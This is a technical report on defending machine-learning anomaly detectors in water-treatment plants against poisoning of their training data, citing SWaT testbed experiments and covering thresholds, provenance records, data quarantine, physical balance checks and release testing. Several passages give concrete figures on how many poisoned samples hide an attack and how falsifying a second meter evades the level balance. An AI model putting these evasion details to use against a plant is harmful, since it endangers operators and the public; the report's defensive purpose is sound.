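These experiments cover slow falsification through a live sensor. The 2026 tests by Ozbek and colleagues concern contaminated archives, where the bad records may arrive all at once.

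### Lowering the threshold

A lower detection threshold makes it harder to poison the detector with false readings. In the SWaT tests, Kravchik and colleagues halved the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 for three attacks. The attacker needed more poison samples, and several attempts failed. Two of those attacks changed the reading gradually, and one or two samples had been enough to hide them at the higher threshold. For another attack, the researchers tried a range of thresholds and found a level below which poisoning no longer worked. That level depended on how many time steps the network processed at once.

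In the example plant, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 would narrow the blind band from 30 centimetres to 15, but it would also cause false alarms when the pump wears. If the worn pump removed 11 cubic metres an hour and the old model still expected 12, the model's error would reach 17 centimetres after 100 minutes of pumping, which is below the old threshold but above the new one.

The SWaT data caused no false alarms at the lower threshold of 0.05, but they cover only a few days. A working plant should first test that threshold on several months of its own verified records, including maintenance periods and changes of season. If it causes too many alarms, operators may mute them, and the plant could end up less protected than before.

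### Giving the network a longer input

Poisoning is harder when an autoencoder rebuilds longer sequences, such as 30 readings at a time instead of two, because each false reading appears in many overlapping sequences and has to fit all of them. Lengthening the detection window delays the alarm without making poisoning harder.

The table gives the number of samples the simpler poisoning method needed for three SWaT attacks at a threshold of 0.2. The detection score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Kravchik and colleagues measured it over all the attacks in the recording.

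| Time steps in the input | Samples to hide a false high level, stage 3 tank | Samples to hide a false high level, stage 1 tank | Samples to hide a false low level, stage 1 tank | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.846 (measured at 1 step) |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 6 | 11 | 35 | 0.831 |
| 30 | 15 | 19 | 32 | 0.828 |

Lengthening the input from 1 step to 30 lowers F1 by about 0.02, which is small compared with the extra work for the attacker. In these three cases, an input of 10 steps gives little protection, and most of the benefit comes from 20 or more. All three attacks still succeeded at 30 steps, so a longer input slows the attacker and gives operators more time to notice, but doesn't reliably stop the attack.

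### Running two detectors together

Kravchik and colleagues also ran two autoencoders in parallel, one reading 2 time steps and the other 22. Either could raise the alarm, so the attacker had to mislead both. They tested the pair only on artificial signals and only against the simpler poisoning method.

| Size of the attack, as a share of the normal span | Short input alone | Long input alone | Both together |
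|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 samples | 3 samples | 12 samples |
| 0.5 | 8 samples | 5 samples | 62 samples |

The improvement is large, especially for the bigger attack, but poisoning still succeeded in both cases. Kravchik and colleagues did not publish a detection score for the two detectors together. Since either detector can raise an alarm, the pair will raise at least as many false alarms as either one alone.

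Each sample in this test lasted two cycles of the signal. The tank in the example plant takes 200 minutes to fill and empty, so 12 samples would last a little over three days and 62 about 17 days. The researchers retrained the detector after every sample. The attack could take much longer in a plant that retrains less often, because the attacker often needs the new model before a larger falsification can pass. If a plant retrained monthly and the attacker could add only one sample each month, 12 samples would take a year and 62 more than five years.

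That estimate is rough, because the tests didn't vary the schedule and an attacker might find a way to combine steps. Retraining less often also leaves the detector more exposed to drift. Still, the estimate is a reason to retrain when the process has changed rather than whenever new data are available. Slow poisoning builds up over several models, so the plant should compare each new model with a trusted reference model as well as with the one before it.

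### Limiting what the network can output

The last layer of the autoencoders in the 2021 and 2022 tests also couldn't produce values outside the normal range by more than half that range's width. However long the poisoning lasted, the autoencoders couldn't learn to reconstruct a reading far beyond those limits.

This measure is easy to build in and has little downside in normal operation. It works best against absurd values, such as a flow many times higher than the pipe can carry, which a simple range check would also catch. It does not help against the overflow attack in the example plant, because 1.20 metres is an ordinary level. The reading is suspicious only because it stays the same while water flows in and the pump is off.

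### How much the attacker has to know

All three studies assume a fully informed attacker, who can test false readings on an exact copy of the detector before using them. This is much harder when the detector is isolated, because an intruder in the monitored zone can't copy the model or see which readings came close to an alarm.

The historian, which stores the plant's data, is in the monitored zone, so an intruder who copies its records can train a detector similar to the isolated one and practise attacks on it. Kloft and Laskov similarly point out that someone who can record the same traffic as a network detector can build approximately the same model. They argue that a detector's security shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret.

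Kravchik and colleagues tested whether poisoned data made for one detector also works on another, again using artificial signals. They first changed the training algorithm but kept the same network. The poisoning had succeeded in 16 settings with the original algorithm, and it also worked in 13 of these with one alternative algorithm and 9 with the other. In their text they report lower success rates, 40% and 28%, apparently because they counted each of the 16 settings twice.

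They then changed the length of the detector's input. Poison made for a short input usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but poison made for a long input usually failed on detectors with shorter ones. An attacker who doesn't know the exact length could therefore make poison for a short input. These tests added all the poison to the training data at once, without first checking whether it would raise an alarm, so a detector that screens each new batch would be harder to fool.

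Kravchik and colleagues made poisoning data for an autoencoder and used it on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the readings. None of the 70 combinations they tried hid the attack. The poisoning reduced the convolutional network's residuals about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to avoid an alarm. The same reduction might have been enough if the convolutional detector had started with smaller residuals or a higher threshold.

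The experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the convolutional network and prepared for it. They also didn't include an autoencoder and a convolutional network running together, which would probably be harder to poison than two autoencoders. Plant operators who can maintain two detectors should choose different types, keep their settings in the detector zone, and assume that a determined attacker will eventually learn which types they are.

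## Verifying data before it is used for retraining

Keeping every reading that raised no alarm is the easiest way to choose training data, but it confirms only that the old model's errors stayed below the detection threshold. Kravchik and colleagues designed their false readings to keep errors below that threshold, so this method doesn't verify the data.

Plants therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the detector. The table lists the steps in working order.

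| Step | Who does it in the example plant | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture a baseline at commissioning | Process engineer | Gives later checks something trustworthy to compare with |
| 2. Hash and time-stamp data on arrival | Receiving computer | Reveals later edits and altered clocks |
| 3. Store data append-only, with a provenance record | Storage server in the detector zone | Prevents silent deletions and corrections |
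| 4. Quarantine the data | Training program, which refuses newer data | Allows time to discover an intrusion or a fault |
| 5. Reconcile the data with the logs | Process engineer and an operator | Finds faults, repairs and attacks recorded as normal |
| 6. Cross-check the data physically | A script, and a person with a dipstick | Finds readings that can't all be true |
| 7. Filter the data | A script | Finds isolated errors and absurd values |
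| 8. Approve the data | Process engineer, then quality manager | Stops changes that nobody can explain |

### A baseline from commissioning

The best time to collect trustworthy data is when the plant or the detector is new. Technicians have just calibrated the sensors, and nobody has had long to tamper with them. In the example plant, the engineer measures the tank with a dipstick at several levels and compares the results with the level sensor. To test the inflow meter, the engineer keeps the pump off for an hour. If the meter reads 6 cubic metres an hour, the dipstick should show a rise of 60 centimetres.

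The plant then records at least four weeks of normal operation, including cleaning and routine maintenance. It should leave out the first start-up, as Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) left out the first six hours of the SWaT recording in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*. They used 30% of the normal recording to set up physical checks, half to find the rules and half to measure how far normal readings deviate from them.

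The engineer signs the baseline and keeps a copy offline. The plant also uses the baseline to train the trusted reference model, a frozen model that later ones can be compared with. Four weeks of spring data provide little information about winter operation, so the plant should add verified data from other seasons without replacing the original baseline.

Operators of an older plant can create a substitute baseline after a maintenance shutdown by recalibrating every sensor by hand. This baseline is weaker because it would include the activity of any intruder who already controls the PLC.

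### Hashes, time stamps and provenance records

The receiving computer in the detector zone groups the readings into hourly batches, adds its own time to each batch and calculates a hash. Each hash should also cover the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, dataₙ, timeₙ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes a single level reading from March, the hash for that hour no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the quality manager should print the latest hash every week and keep it in the safe. Those 64 characters are enough to check all the data recorded before them.

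A provenance record is a tamper-evident account of where a piece of training data came from and what was done to it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with five partners, recommends keeping these records in a signed, append-only database. Anyone who corrects the data signs the correction and stores it as a new entry, so the original survives. The record for one day in the example plant might look like this:

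| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Level sensor, two flow meters and pump state, with serial numbers and calibration dates |
| Route | Network tap and data diode; the historian's copy agrees |
| Period | 14 April, 1,440 readings, none missing |
| Clocks | PLC and receiving computer within one second |
| Exclusions | 09:00 to 11:30, pump inspection, work order 212 |
| Balance of level and flows | 4 centimetres out; limit 14 |
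| Preprocessing | Script version 3.2 |
| Decision | Approved on 16 June by the process engineer and the quality manager |
| Used in | Model 14 |

The plant can use the last line to identify which model to withdraw if the level sensor turns out to have been faulty that day. Rejected data should stay in the archive too, marked as unfit for training, because investigators may need it.

### How long to quarantine new data

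A data quarantine is a waiting period before new data may enter a training set. Kloft and Laskov suggested perhaps 24 hours, which is long enough to estimate a false-alarm rate but usually too short to discover an intruder. Nijsse and colleagues cite a Dragos figure that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks in 2025. A group that wants to poison a detector has more reason to stay hidden than one that wants a ransom, so 60 days is a reasonable starting point for the example plant.

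The quarantine forces an attacker to stay undetected for those 60 days as well as for the time it takes to supply the false readings. For training data collected from public websites, the NSA similarly recommends any reasonable method that requires an attacker to control the data for longer.

A passed calibration check is a better reason to release data for retraining than elapsed time alone. If the dipstick agrees with the level sensor on 1 April and again on 1 June, the readings in between have a good check at each end. If they disagree on 1 June, nobody knows when the error began, so the plant should reject everything since 1 April. An error that began and ended between the two dates would still get through, so the physical checks described below also have to cover that period.

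The quarantine also keeps the model at least two months out of date. This delay hardly matters if the pump loses a twelfth of its capacity over a year, but if engineers install a stronger pump, the detector could raise false alarms for two months. In that case, the engineer can test the new pump by hand, release a few days of data early, and note the exception in the provenance record.

### Reconciling the data with the logs

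While the data are on hold, the engineer compares them with the maintenance orders, the operators' log, incident reports, muted alarms and the integrator's remote sessions. Every logged event should be visible in the readings. If a work order lists the pump as out of service from 09:00 to 11:00 but the outflow meter shows 12 cubic metres an hour until 10:00, then the order, a clock or the meter is wrong. Every unusual stretch of readings should also have a log entry, and any without one should stay out of training until someone can explain it.

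Excluding only the logged minutes is not enough. In SWaT, the readings took nearly two hours to settle after one twelve-minute attack.

A small omission from the logs can matter. Three months of readings taken once a minute come to about 129,600, and a single unlogged day of manual operation would account for more than 1% of them.

### What contaminated records did to eleven detectors

Ozbek and colleagues tested what happens when such records get into the training data. They trained eleven detectors on normal SWaT readings, then contaminated those readings in three ways:

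- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records and treated them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection did the same with the attack records closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise altered some of the stored normal readings by random amounts, typically about 15% of each signal's standard deviation.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, and each test was repeated with three random seeds. In the table, the missed-attack rate is the share of attack records that the detector failed to flag after training on clean data. The last column is the clean F1 minus the largest loss in any of the twelve contaminated settings.

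| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Clean missed-attack rate | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 20% | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How sparse its surroundings are compared with its neighbours' | 0.876 | 14% | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Spread of the angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.200 |
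| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after reduction to a few combinations of signals | 0.813 | 31% | 0.768 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | Rarity of each signal's value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.764 |
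| Clusters (CBLOF) | Distance to the large clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 42% | 0.733 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.600 |

LOF, ABOD and KNN were among the five best detectors on clean data and did worst after contamination. With only 1% contamination, injected at random, their F1 scores fell to 0.398, 0.305 and 0.335, and the LSTM autoencoder's fell to 0.440. In at least one contaminated setting, LOF, ABOD and KNN each missed more than about 70% of attack records. These three detectors classify a reading by comparing it with the closest training readings, so an injected attack record can make a similar attack look normal.

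The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest score at 10% random injection. Contamination hardly affected PCA, the one-class SVM, histograms and the isolation forest, which base their scores on broad features of the training data. The isolation forest lost no performance, but it misses 42% of attack records even after clean training. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the one-class SVM the best compromise. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for KNN.

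These results mainly concern careless data handling. In the Antidote study, the attacker misled a PCA detector by adding traffic designed to do so, so PCA's stability here doesn't show that it can resist a deliberate attack.

Ozbek and colleagues calibrated every threshold on clean validation data that included labelled attacks, which is more favourable data than most plants have.

The researchers also didn't test all the detectors in the same way. For ten of them, they divided individual readings at random between training, validation and testing, so readings taken seconds apart could land in different sets. An injected attack record could then be nearly identical to one in the test data, which probably exaggerates the damage to LOF, ABOD and KNN. For the LSTM autoencoder, they kept the readings in time order and scored sequences of 30, counting a sequence as an attack if it contained any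 attack reading, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. They also chose the settings of both autoencoders partly for resistance to 10% similarity-targeted injection, so a plant that tunes only for clean data might get worse results.

Wrong labels can also make network detectors much less accurate. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) assigned false labels to training traffic from internet-connected devices, and accuracy fell by up to 40%. Their detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, so the loss may differ for detectors trained only on normal data.

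### Checking the level against the flows

Logs can't reveal a false reading that nobody noticed, but physics sometimes can. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. Over a period of T hours, the gap between the reported level and the flows is

E(T) = L(T) − L(0) − (V_in − V_out) / A

L is the reported level, V_in and V_out are the volumes the flow meters recorded, and A is the tank's floor area. If every instrument were exact, E would be zero.

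A taller tank with the same floor area as the example tank, 10 square metres, takes in 20 cubic metres of water an hour and releases 18. The remaining 2 cubic metres should raise the level by 0.20 metres an hour. If the sensor reports a rise of only 0.15 metres an hour, its reading is 5 centimetres too low after an hour. After a day, the level has risen 4.8 metres but the sensor has reported a rise of 3.6, a gap of 1.2 metres.

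Flow meters are never exact, so the plant has to know how much of that gap they could explain. An error of 0.5% is 0.10 cubic metres an hour on the inflow and 0.09 on the outflow. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to

√(0.10² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.135 cubic metres an hour

Over 24 hours this amounts to 3.2 cubic metres, or about 0.32 metres of level. Even if both errors acted in the same direction, they could explain only 0.46 metres of a 1.2-metre gap.

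Checking over a longer period makes false readings easier to detect, because the gap grows while ripples and sensor noise stay about the same size. This doesn't work for every false reading, because if the meters have a constant error, the gap that error can explain grows just as fast. A sensor that drifts by 1.3 centimetres an hour could therefore stay within the meters' likely error indefinitely, yet be 31 centimetres wrong after a day, which is slightly more than the example detector's blind band.

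The plant can tighten the check by measuring the meters' usual error during the baseline period and subtracting it. A daily dipstick reading helps more, since it shows the accumulated error directly.

The balance also helps to distinguish wear from falsification. When the example plant's pump wears and removes 11 cubic metres an hour instead of 12, the level falls more slowly, but the outflow meter shows 11, so the level still matches the measured flows. The limit in the plant's provenance record comes from the same calculation as before. About 144 cubic metres enter and leave the tank each day, and errors of 0.5% on both meters could together put the calculated level off by 14 centimetres over a day.

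### Rules that a program can learn

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a similar balance for each tank in SWaT. The method predicts each tank's level from the flows and raises an alarm when the average error over a series of readings passes a threshold. Nijsse and colleagues apply such rules to training data before it reaches the model. Their program learns tank balances and rules about pumps and valves from clean recordings. For example, a pump should deliver roughly its usual flow when running and none when stopped.

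Each rule's tolerance is 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the error in clean readings. The program rejects a batch of data if more than 1% of its readings break any rule. Across three water datasets, it accepted all 25 clean training sets, in which at most 0.51% of readings broke a rule. In data where the researchers had shifted pump states in time, shuffled them or scaled the flows, the average share of readings that broke a rule ranged from 22% to 99%.

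The rules caught a much smaller share of real attacks. Five rules caught 12 of the 35 attack periods in SWaT, and nine rules caught 20. The rules can miss attacks on stages without flow meters and changes small enough to resemble noise. The program had no tank balances for one dataset, where it accepted 23.5% of the batches with scaled flows.

Nijsse and colleagues designed the method for several plants that train one shared detector without sharing their readings. They also tested it against an attacker who knew the rules and adjusted poisoned data to satisfy them. With nine rules, the check prevented 78% of the loss in detection (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). However, the poisoned data came from recorded attacks, not slow falsification.

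Detecting slow falsification requires comparing readings over a longer period. In one of the attacks the rules caught, the reported level fell by 1 millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. The error in the tall tank's reading grows at 1/72 of that rate, so it changes by only 0.07 millimetres in the five seconds between the readings the program compares. The plant should therefore run the daily balance as well.

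Genuine data in the wrong order also passed the rule checks. When the researchers cut genuine recordings into blocks and rearranged them, at most 0.36% of readings broke a rule, because only the joins between blocks looked wrong. Searching for stretches that exactly repeat earlier recordings would catch a simple replay. The search needs readings at full precision, since an ordinary tank cycle rounded to the nearest centimetre may repeat exactly without any replay.

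### If a flow meter is false too

An attacker can make the tall tank's flows and level agree again by falsifying one flow meter. If the inflow meter reads 2.5% low, at 19.5 cubic metres an hour instead of 20, the rise calculated from the flows is 0.15 metres an hour. This matches the false level sensor's reading and hides an error of 1.2 metres a day.

Operators then have to compare the tank's meters with others. The false inflow is 12 cubic metres a day lower than the true one, so if an upstream meter recorded 480 cubic metres and this one recorded 468, errors of 0.5% don't explain the difference. If the attacker falsifies the outflow meter instead, the next tank receives 12 cubic metres less than its own balance requires. To hide this, the attacker has to keep falsifying meters until the water reaches a point where it is no longer measured. A supplier's billing meter is useful because the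 attacker may have no access to it.

*INVARLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to help find physical rules, lists both balances and links between pressure and flow in SWaT. A pipe's pressure readings can therefore help check its flow meter. A plant without pressure sensors can close the tank's outlet for half an hour and measure the rise with a dipstick. In a tank with an area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 20 cubic metres an hour would raise the level by 1 metre, and 19.5 would raise it by 97.5 centimetres. Staff shouldn't announce the test in advance, because an attacker could stop falsifying the meter's readings during the test.

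Heating and cooling processes need an energy balance. The heat that water absorbs each second equals its mass flow times its specific heat times the rise in temperature. Heating 5 cubic metres of water an hour by 10 °C takes about 58 kilowatts. If the electricity meter shows 58 kilowatts but the temperature sensors report a rise of only 8 °C, a fifth of the energy is unaccounted for. Some of it may have escaped through the pipes, so the plant has to measure normal heat losses during the baseline period.

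Engineers will probably have to write these balances themselves. When Nijsse and colleagues tested their program on a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, it found only three weak rules and accepted every batch of data. Its rules can only add and subtract signals, but a heat balance requires multiplying flow by temperature.

### Independent sensors

A second sensor can reveal an error that no balance can, such as a level reading that is always 20 centimetres too low. It works best if it measures a different quantity. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)* (2018) gives the example of a pressure sensor at the bottom of a tank. Water pressure equals density times gravity times depth, so 1.80 metres of water produces 17.7 kilopascals and 1.20 metres 11.8. If the level sensor reads 1.20 metres and the pressure sensor reads 17.7 kilopascals, one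 of them is wrong.

The pressure sensor should come from another manufacturer, have its own cable and send its readings to the detector zone without going through the PLC, to make it harder for an attacker to corrupt both. Such an independent route is often called "out-of-band". NIST suggests a separate monitoring network for field devices, or a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the process). It advises plants to decide where these are worth having based on their own risks. The most critical process is the natural place to start.

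People can also provide an independent check. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output with their own senses or with vibration, temperature and voltage readings. An operator who sees water near the rim of the tank can tell that a reading of 1.20 metres is wrong.

### Recognising a sensor by its noise

A level sensor's readings vary slightly even when the water is still. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes how to use this variation as a fingerprint. The plant records readings while the level is constant and subtracts their average, and the distribution of what remains is characteristic of that sensor. Because tiny manufacturing differences cause the variation, the fingerprint can distinguish even sensors of the same type. The method needs no extra hardware.

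In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) tested fingerprinting on 44 sensors of six types from water treatment and distribution systems, and identified the sensors with up to 97% accuracy. The fingerprint can reveal that someone has replaced a sensor. To their surprise, it also revealed attacks that fed a false physical signal to a genuine sensor.

Even at 97% accuracy, an hourly check would be wrong about five times a week, so a single mismatch should prompt an inspection, not automatic rejection of the data. The example plant would also need more frequent readings than the historian's one a minute and would have to subtract the normal rise and fall of the water. An attacker who reprograms the genuine sensor to add a slowly growing error may leave its noise intact, so the fingerprint would still match.

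### Authenticated protocols

Many sensors and actuators, and the protocols they use, cannot prove who sent a message. NIST warns that attackers can replay, change or invent the data these devices send. Secure versions of common industrial protocols, including DNP3 and Modbus, add a signature to each message so the receiver can check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way.

These versions have existed since the early 2000s, but many plants still don't use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports on interviews that CISA held with operators in five sectors. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component. Most interviewees found the necessary keys and certificates difficult to manage, and some worried that an expired certificate would block a safety message. Signing could also delay messages,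 which matters for some electrical protection systems that have a 3-millisecond limit, but not for the example tank.

Plants can sign messages without encrypting them, so a detector on a network tap can still read the traffic. Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make monitoring harder. A gateway that signs older devices' traffic between parts of the network is cheaper, but the traffic between the device and the gateway stays unprotected. CISA's guidance prioritizes remote access and firmware uploads, so the example plant could start with the integrator's connection and add signed readings when it next replaces the PLC.

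A signature proves that the PLC sent the value 1.20 metres, but the PLC may have received that value from a false sensor. The plant therefore still needs the other checks.

| What is false | Balance of level and flows | Separate pressure sensor | Noise fingerprint | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder on the network slowly changes the level | Reveals it if the change exceeds meter error | Reveals it | May miss it | Reveal it |
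| A replacement sensor always reads 20 centimetres low | Misses it | Reveals it | Probably reveals it | Miss it if the PLC does the signing |
| The genuine sensor drifts after reprogramming | Reveals it if the drift exceeds meter error | Reveals it | Probably misses it | Miss it |
| The level sensor and a flow meter are false in step | Misses it, unless another meter disagrees | Reveals it | Depends on how the attacker did it | Miss it if the sensors themselves are false |

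The pressure sensor performs best in this comparison, unless the attacker has corrupted it too. For a small plant with one important tank, it is probably the first of these measures to buy.

### What a statistical filter misses

Statistical filtering, which the NSA recommends before every training run, looks for readings that differ from the rest of the data. It finds isolated errors well, such as a level reading of 9.99 metres when a sensor restarts, but is weak against gradual change because each new reading looks much like the last.

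Suppose random variation in the example plant's inflow meter has a standard deviation of 0.1 cubic metres an hour. The filter flags any day whose average differs from that of the previous seven days by more than three standard deviations, or 0.3. If the reported inflow falls by 0.02 a day while the true inflow stays at 6, each day's average is only 0.08 below that of the previous seven days, so the filter flags nothing. After 30 days the meter reads 5.4, which is 10% too low.

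Comparing each day with the commissioning baseline would flag the change after about two weeks, but it would also flag a drop in inflow caused by a dry season. The tank balance can distinguish the two. With the pump off, an inflow of 5.4 should raise the level by 54 centimetres an hour. If the level rises by 60 instead, the meter is wrong, while a rise of 54 means that less water really is coming in.

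The NSA advises operators that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, since most slow changes in a plant are harmless, but it would be dangerous as a rule for accepting training data because slow poisoning is designed to look like drift.

A filter can also remove too much. Cleaning cycles and heavy rain produce unusual readings, and a model that has never been trained on them will raise false alarms the next time they occur. The filter should therefore mark readings for the engineer to review instead of deleting them. If it marks more than 1% of a batch, the plant should hold the whole batch until someone knows why.

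### The engineer's approval

CISA says plants need their operators' expertise to build good training data, partly because rare safety-related situations are hard to capture. In the example plant, the process engineer receives a short summary of each month's data, with the daily balance, the dipstick readings, the excluded periods, the marked readings and every lasting change since the baseline.

For each lasting change, the engineer writes down a physical cause and the evidence for it, such as "Outflow down 8%, worn impeller found on 3 May". If the entry is only a guess, such as "Probably drift", the data stay in quarantine. The quality manager then checks the entries against the maintenance orders and adds a second signature, which makes it harder for one insider to approve false data.

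Monthly approvals can easily become routine. To test for this, the quality manager can occasionally add a copy of one day's data with altered readings to the review, record the date in a sealed note, and remove the copy afterwards. If the engineer approves the altered data, the summary probably needs to show the checks more clearly.

The training program should accept only data that carry both signatures, and it should recalculate the hash chain before training starts. If the stored data fail their integrity check, NSA advises stopping the training run and auditing the whole database.

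## Testing, releasing and rolling back a retrained model

The plant may train a new model on data that have left quarantine and carry both signatures, but it still has to decide whether it needs one. Each time the detector is retrained, any false readings that the checks missed could influence it.

### Whether to retrain at all

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies for programs that recognise malicious software: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining only when the data have measurably changed. Plants can also use continuous learning, in which the model updates with each new batch of readings.

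A frozen model is the safest against poisoning, because false readings can't change it after its first training, but how long it stays useful depends on the plant. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, describe two changes at the SWaT testbed over five years. The time an inlet valve took to open or close rose from between 7 and 9 seconds to between 12 and 15. The level in one tank, which had stayed between 800 and 1,000 millimetres, later ranged from 250 to 1,000. Both changes caused false alarms.

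*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* found a faster decline on the same testbed. A model trained on the 2015 recordings raised three or four false alarms an hour on recordings from 2017. Resetting its threshold with the 2017 data, without changing the network, brought the false alarms back down, and so did training a new model on those data. But neither version detected the attacks recorded in 2019 very well. Each of those recordings contained only five or six attacks, and the testbed's configuration may have changed in between, so a model's performance might decline more slowly in an ordinary plant. The result is still a reason not to treat a low false-alarm rate as proof that a detector works.

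Much of the published advice favours frequent updates. Raman and colleagues recommend online learning at regular intervals, and CISA advises continuously refining models with new plant data. Both are mainly concerned with accuracy, but continuous learning is hard to defend against poisoning because the model changes before anyone can test it.

| Policy | When false readings can change the model | Main drawback | Where it fits |
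|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Only before the first training | More false alarms or missed attacks as the plant ages | Steady processes |
| Retraining for a stated cause | At each retraining, after checks | Someone has to notice the drift and explain it | Most plants, including the example plant |
| Scheduled retraining | At regular, predictable times | Some retraining brings no benefit | Steady wear or strong seasons |
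| Continuous learning | All the time | No finished version to test before use | Processes that change too fast for staff to review, with a frozen model alongside |

Operators can sometimes remove the drift instead of retraining the model. If a pump has worn, for example, fitting a new impeller restores the behaviour that the old model was trained on, so the detector needs no new training data.

A drift alarm also doesn't show that a new model would be better. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, tested this on three network-traffic datasets, none of them specifically industrial. The existing model was trained on 2,000 examples each of normal and attack traffic, and its replacements on only 512 of each. When the traffic hadn't changed, automatically releasing every replacement lowered accuracy by 1.7, 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points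 on the three datasets. The loss almost disappeared when the replacements were also trained on 2,000 examples of each.

A check on 32 labelled examples recovered most or all of the loss from smaller training sets, but brought no average benefit when the replacement models were trained on as much data as the original. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, releasing every new model never did worse than keeping the old one. For accuracy alone, enough training data may matter more than a release test. The example plant should train each new model on at least as much data as the last, including the commissioning baseline. It still needs release tests, because poisoning can make a model miss one particular attack without lowering its average accuracy.

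### A secret set of tests

A release gate is the set of tests and approvals that a retrained model must pass before the plant uses it. Testing only for false alarms isn't enough, because the models that Kravchik and colleagues successfully poisoned raised none on clean, normal readings and would all have passed.

The gate's test set therefore needs attacks too. The example plant can record some during maintenance, with a signal generator in place of the level sensor. It can simulate others by starting from verified readings, falsifying one signal and calculating how the PLC and the water would respond. For one tank, this takes little more than calculating the change in level from the flows in and out. The set should also include faults, such as a pump that runs without moving any water.

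Some of the tests should use kinds of attack that nobody considered when designing the detector. Raman and colleagues describe a detector that was trained on labelled attacks. It caught more than 99.93% of the known attacks without a false alarm, but couldn't detect new ones. They consider it infeasible in practice to generate and test every combination of attacked components.

The quality manager keeps the test set on a disk in the safe and runs it on a computer with no network connection. The engineer sees the scores but not the recordings, and so cannot gradually tune the model to pass these particular tests. An intruder who obtained the set could poison the model so that it still detected the attacks in the set but missed others. Altering the set would be worse, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues say their method does not defend against manipulated test data.

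The score should count attacks, not individual readings. In the 2015 SWaT recordings, a single attack accounts for more than 40% of all attack readings, so a detector that catches it can score well even if it misses most of the others. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* reports an autoencoder with an F1 of 0.72 that caught only 5 of the 41 attacks. The paper's own model scored only slightly higher, at 0.77, but caught 15. Each test also needs a deadline for detection. An alarm 110 minutes into the overflow attack would count as a detection in most published tables, but it would leave the operator only ten minutes to respond.

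### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a new model catches all 30 attacks in the set. If it really misses a share p of such attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty trials without a miss are therefore compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. One miss in 30 raises this upper limit to about 15%. The plant needs about 60 trials without a miss to bring the limit below 5%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%.

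The trials must also be independent. Thirty recordings of the overflow attack, started at different hours, may provide little more information than one. Even 300 varied tests give no certainty about an attacker who looks for the one attack that the model misses, because the formula is valid only if real attacks resemble a random draw from the test set. The result is best read as a limit on what the tests have shown, not as the chance that the next attack will succeed.

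The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a month without one is still consistent with a rate of about one every ten days. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* cites the view that industrial users may find even one false alarm in six months excessive. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that takes about 18 months without a false alarm. The plant can save time by replaying verified normal readings that the model hasn't trained on.

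### Comparing with the trusted reference model

The gate compares each new model with the trusted reference model from commissioning as well as with the version it replaces, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

In the example plant, the blind band is a convenient measure. The test program freezes the reported level in recordings with the pump off and measures how far the true level has risen when the residual first crosses the threshold. For the reference model, the average over 100 recordings is 30.0 centimetres.

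Suppose the gate accepts any model whose blind band is at most 2% wider than its predecessor's. After n releases at the limit, the width is

30 × 1.02ⁿ centimetres

| Releases | Total loosening | Blind band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30.6 cm |
| 6 | 13% | 33.8 cm |
| 12 | 27% | 38.0 cm |
| 24 | 61% | 48.3 cm |
| 36 | 104% | 61.2 cm |

No single release looks worrying. In the original overflow example, the smallest of the first three level errors was 36 centimetres. But if the permitted error grows while the reconstructions stay the same, the tenth release no longer raises the alarm in the third minute.

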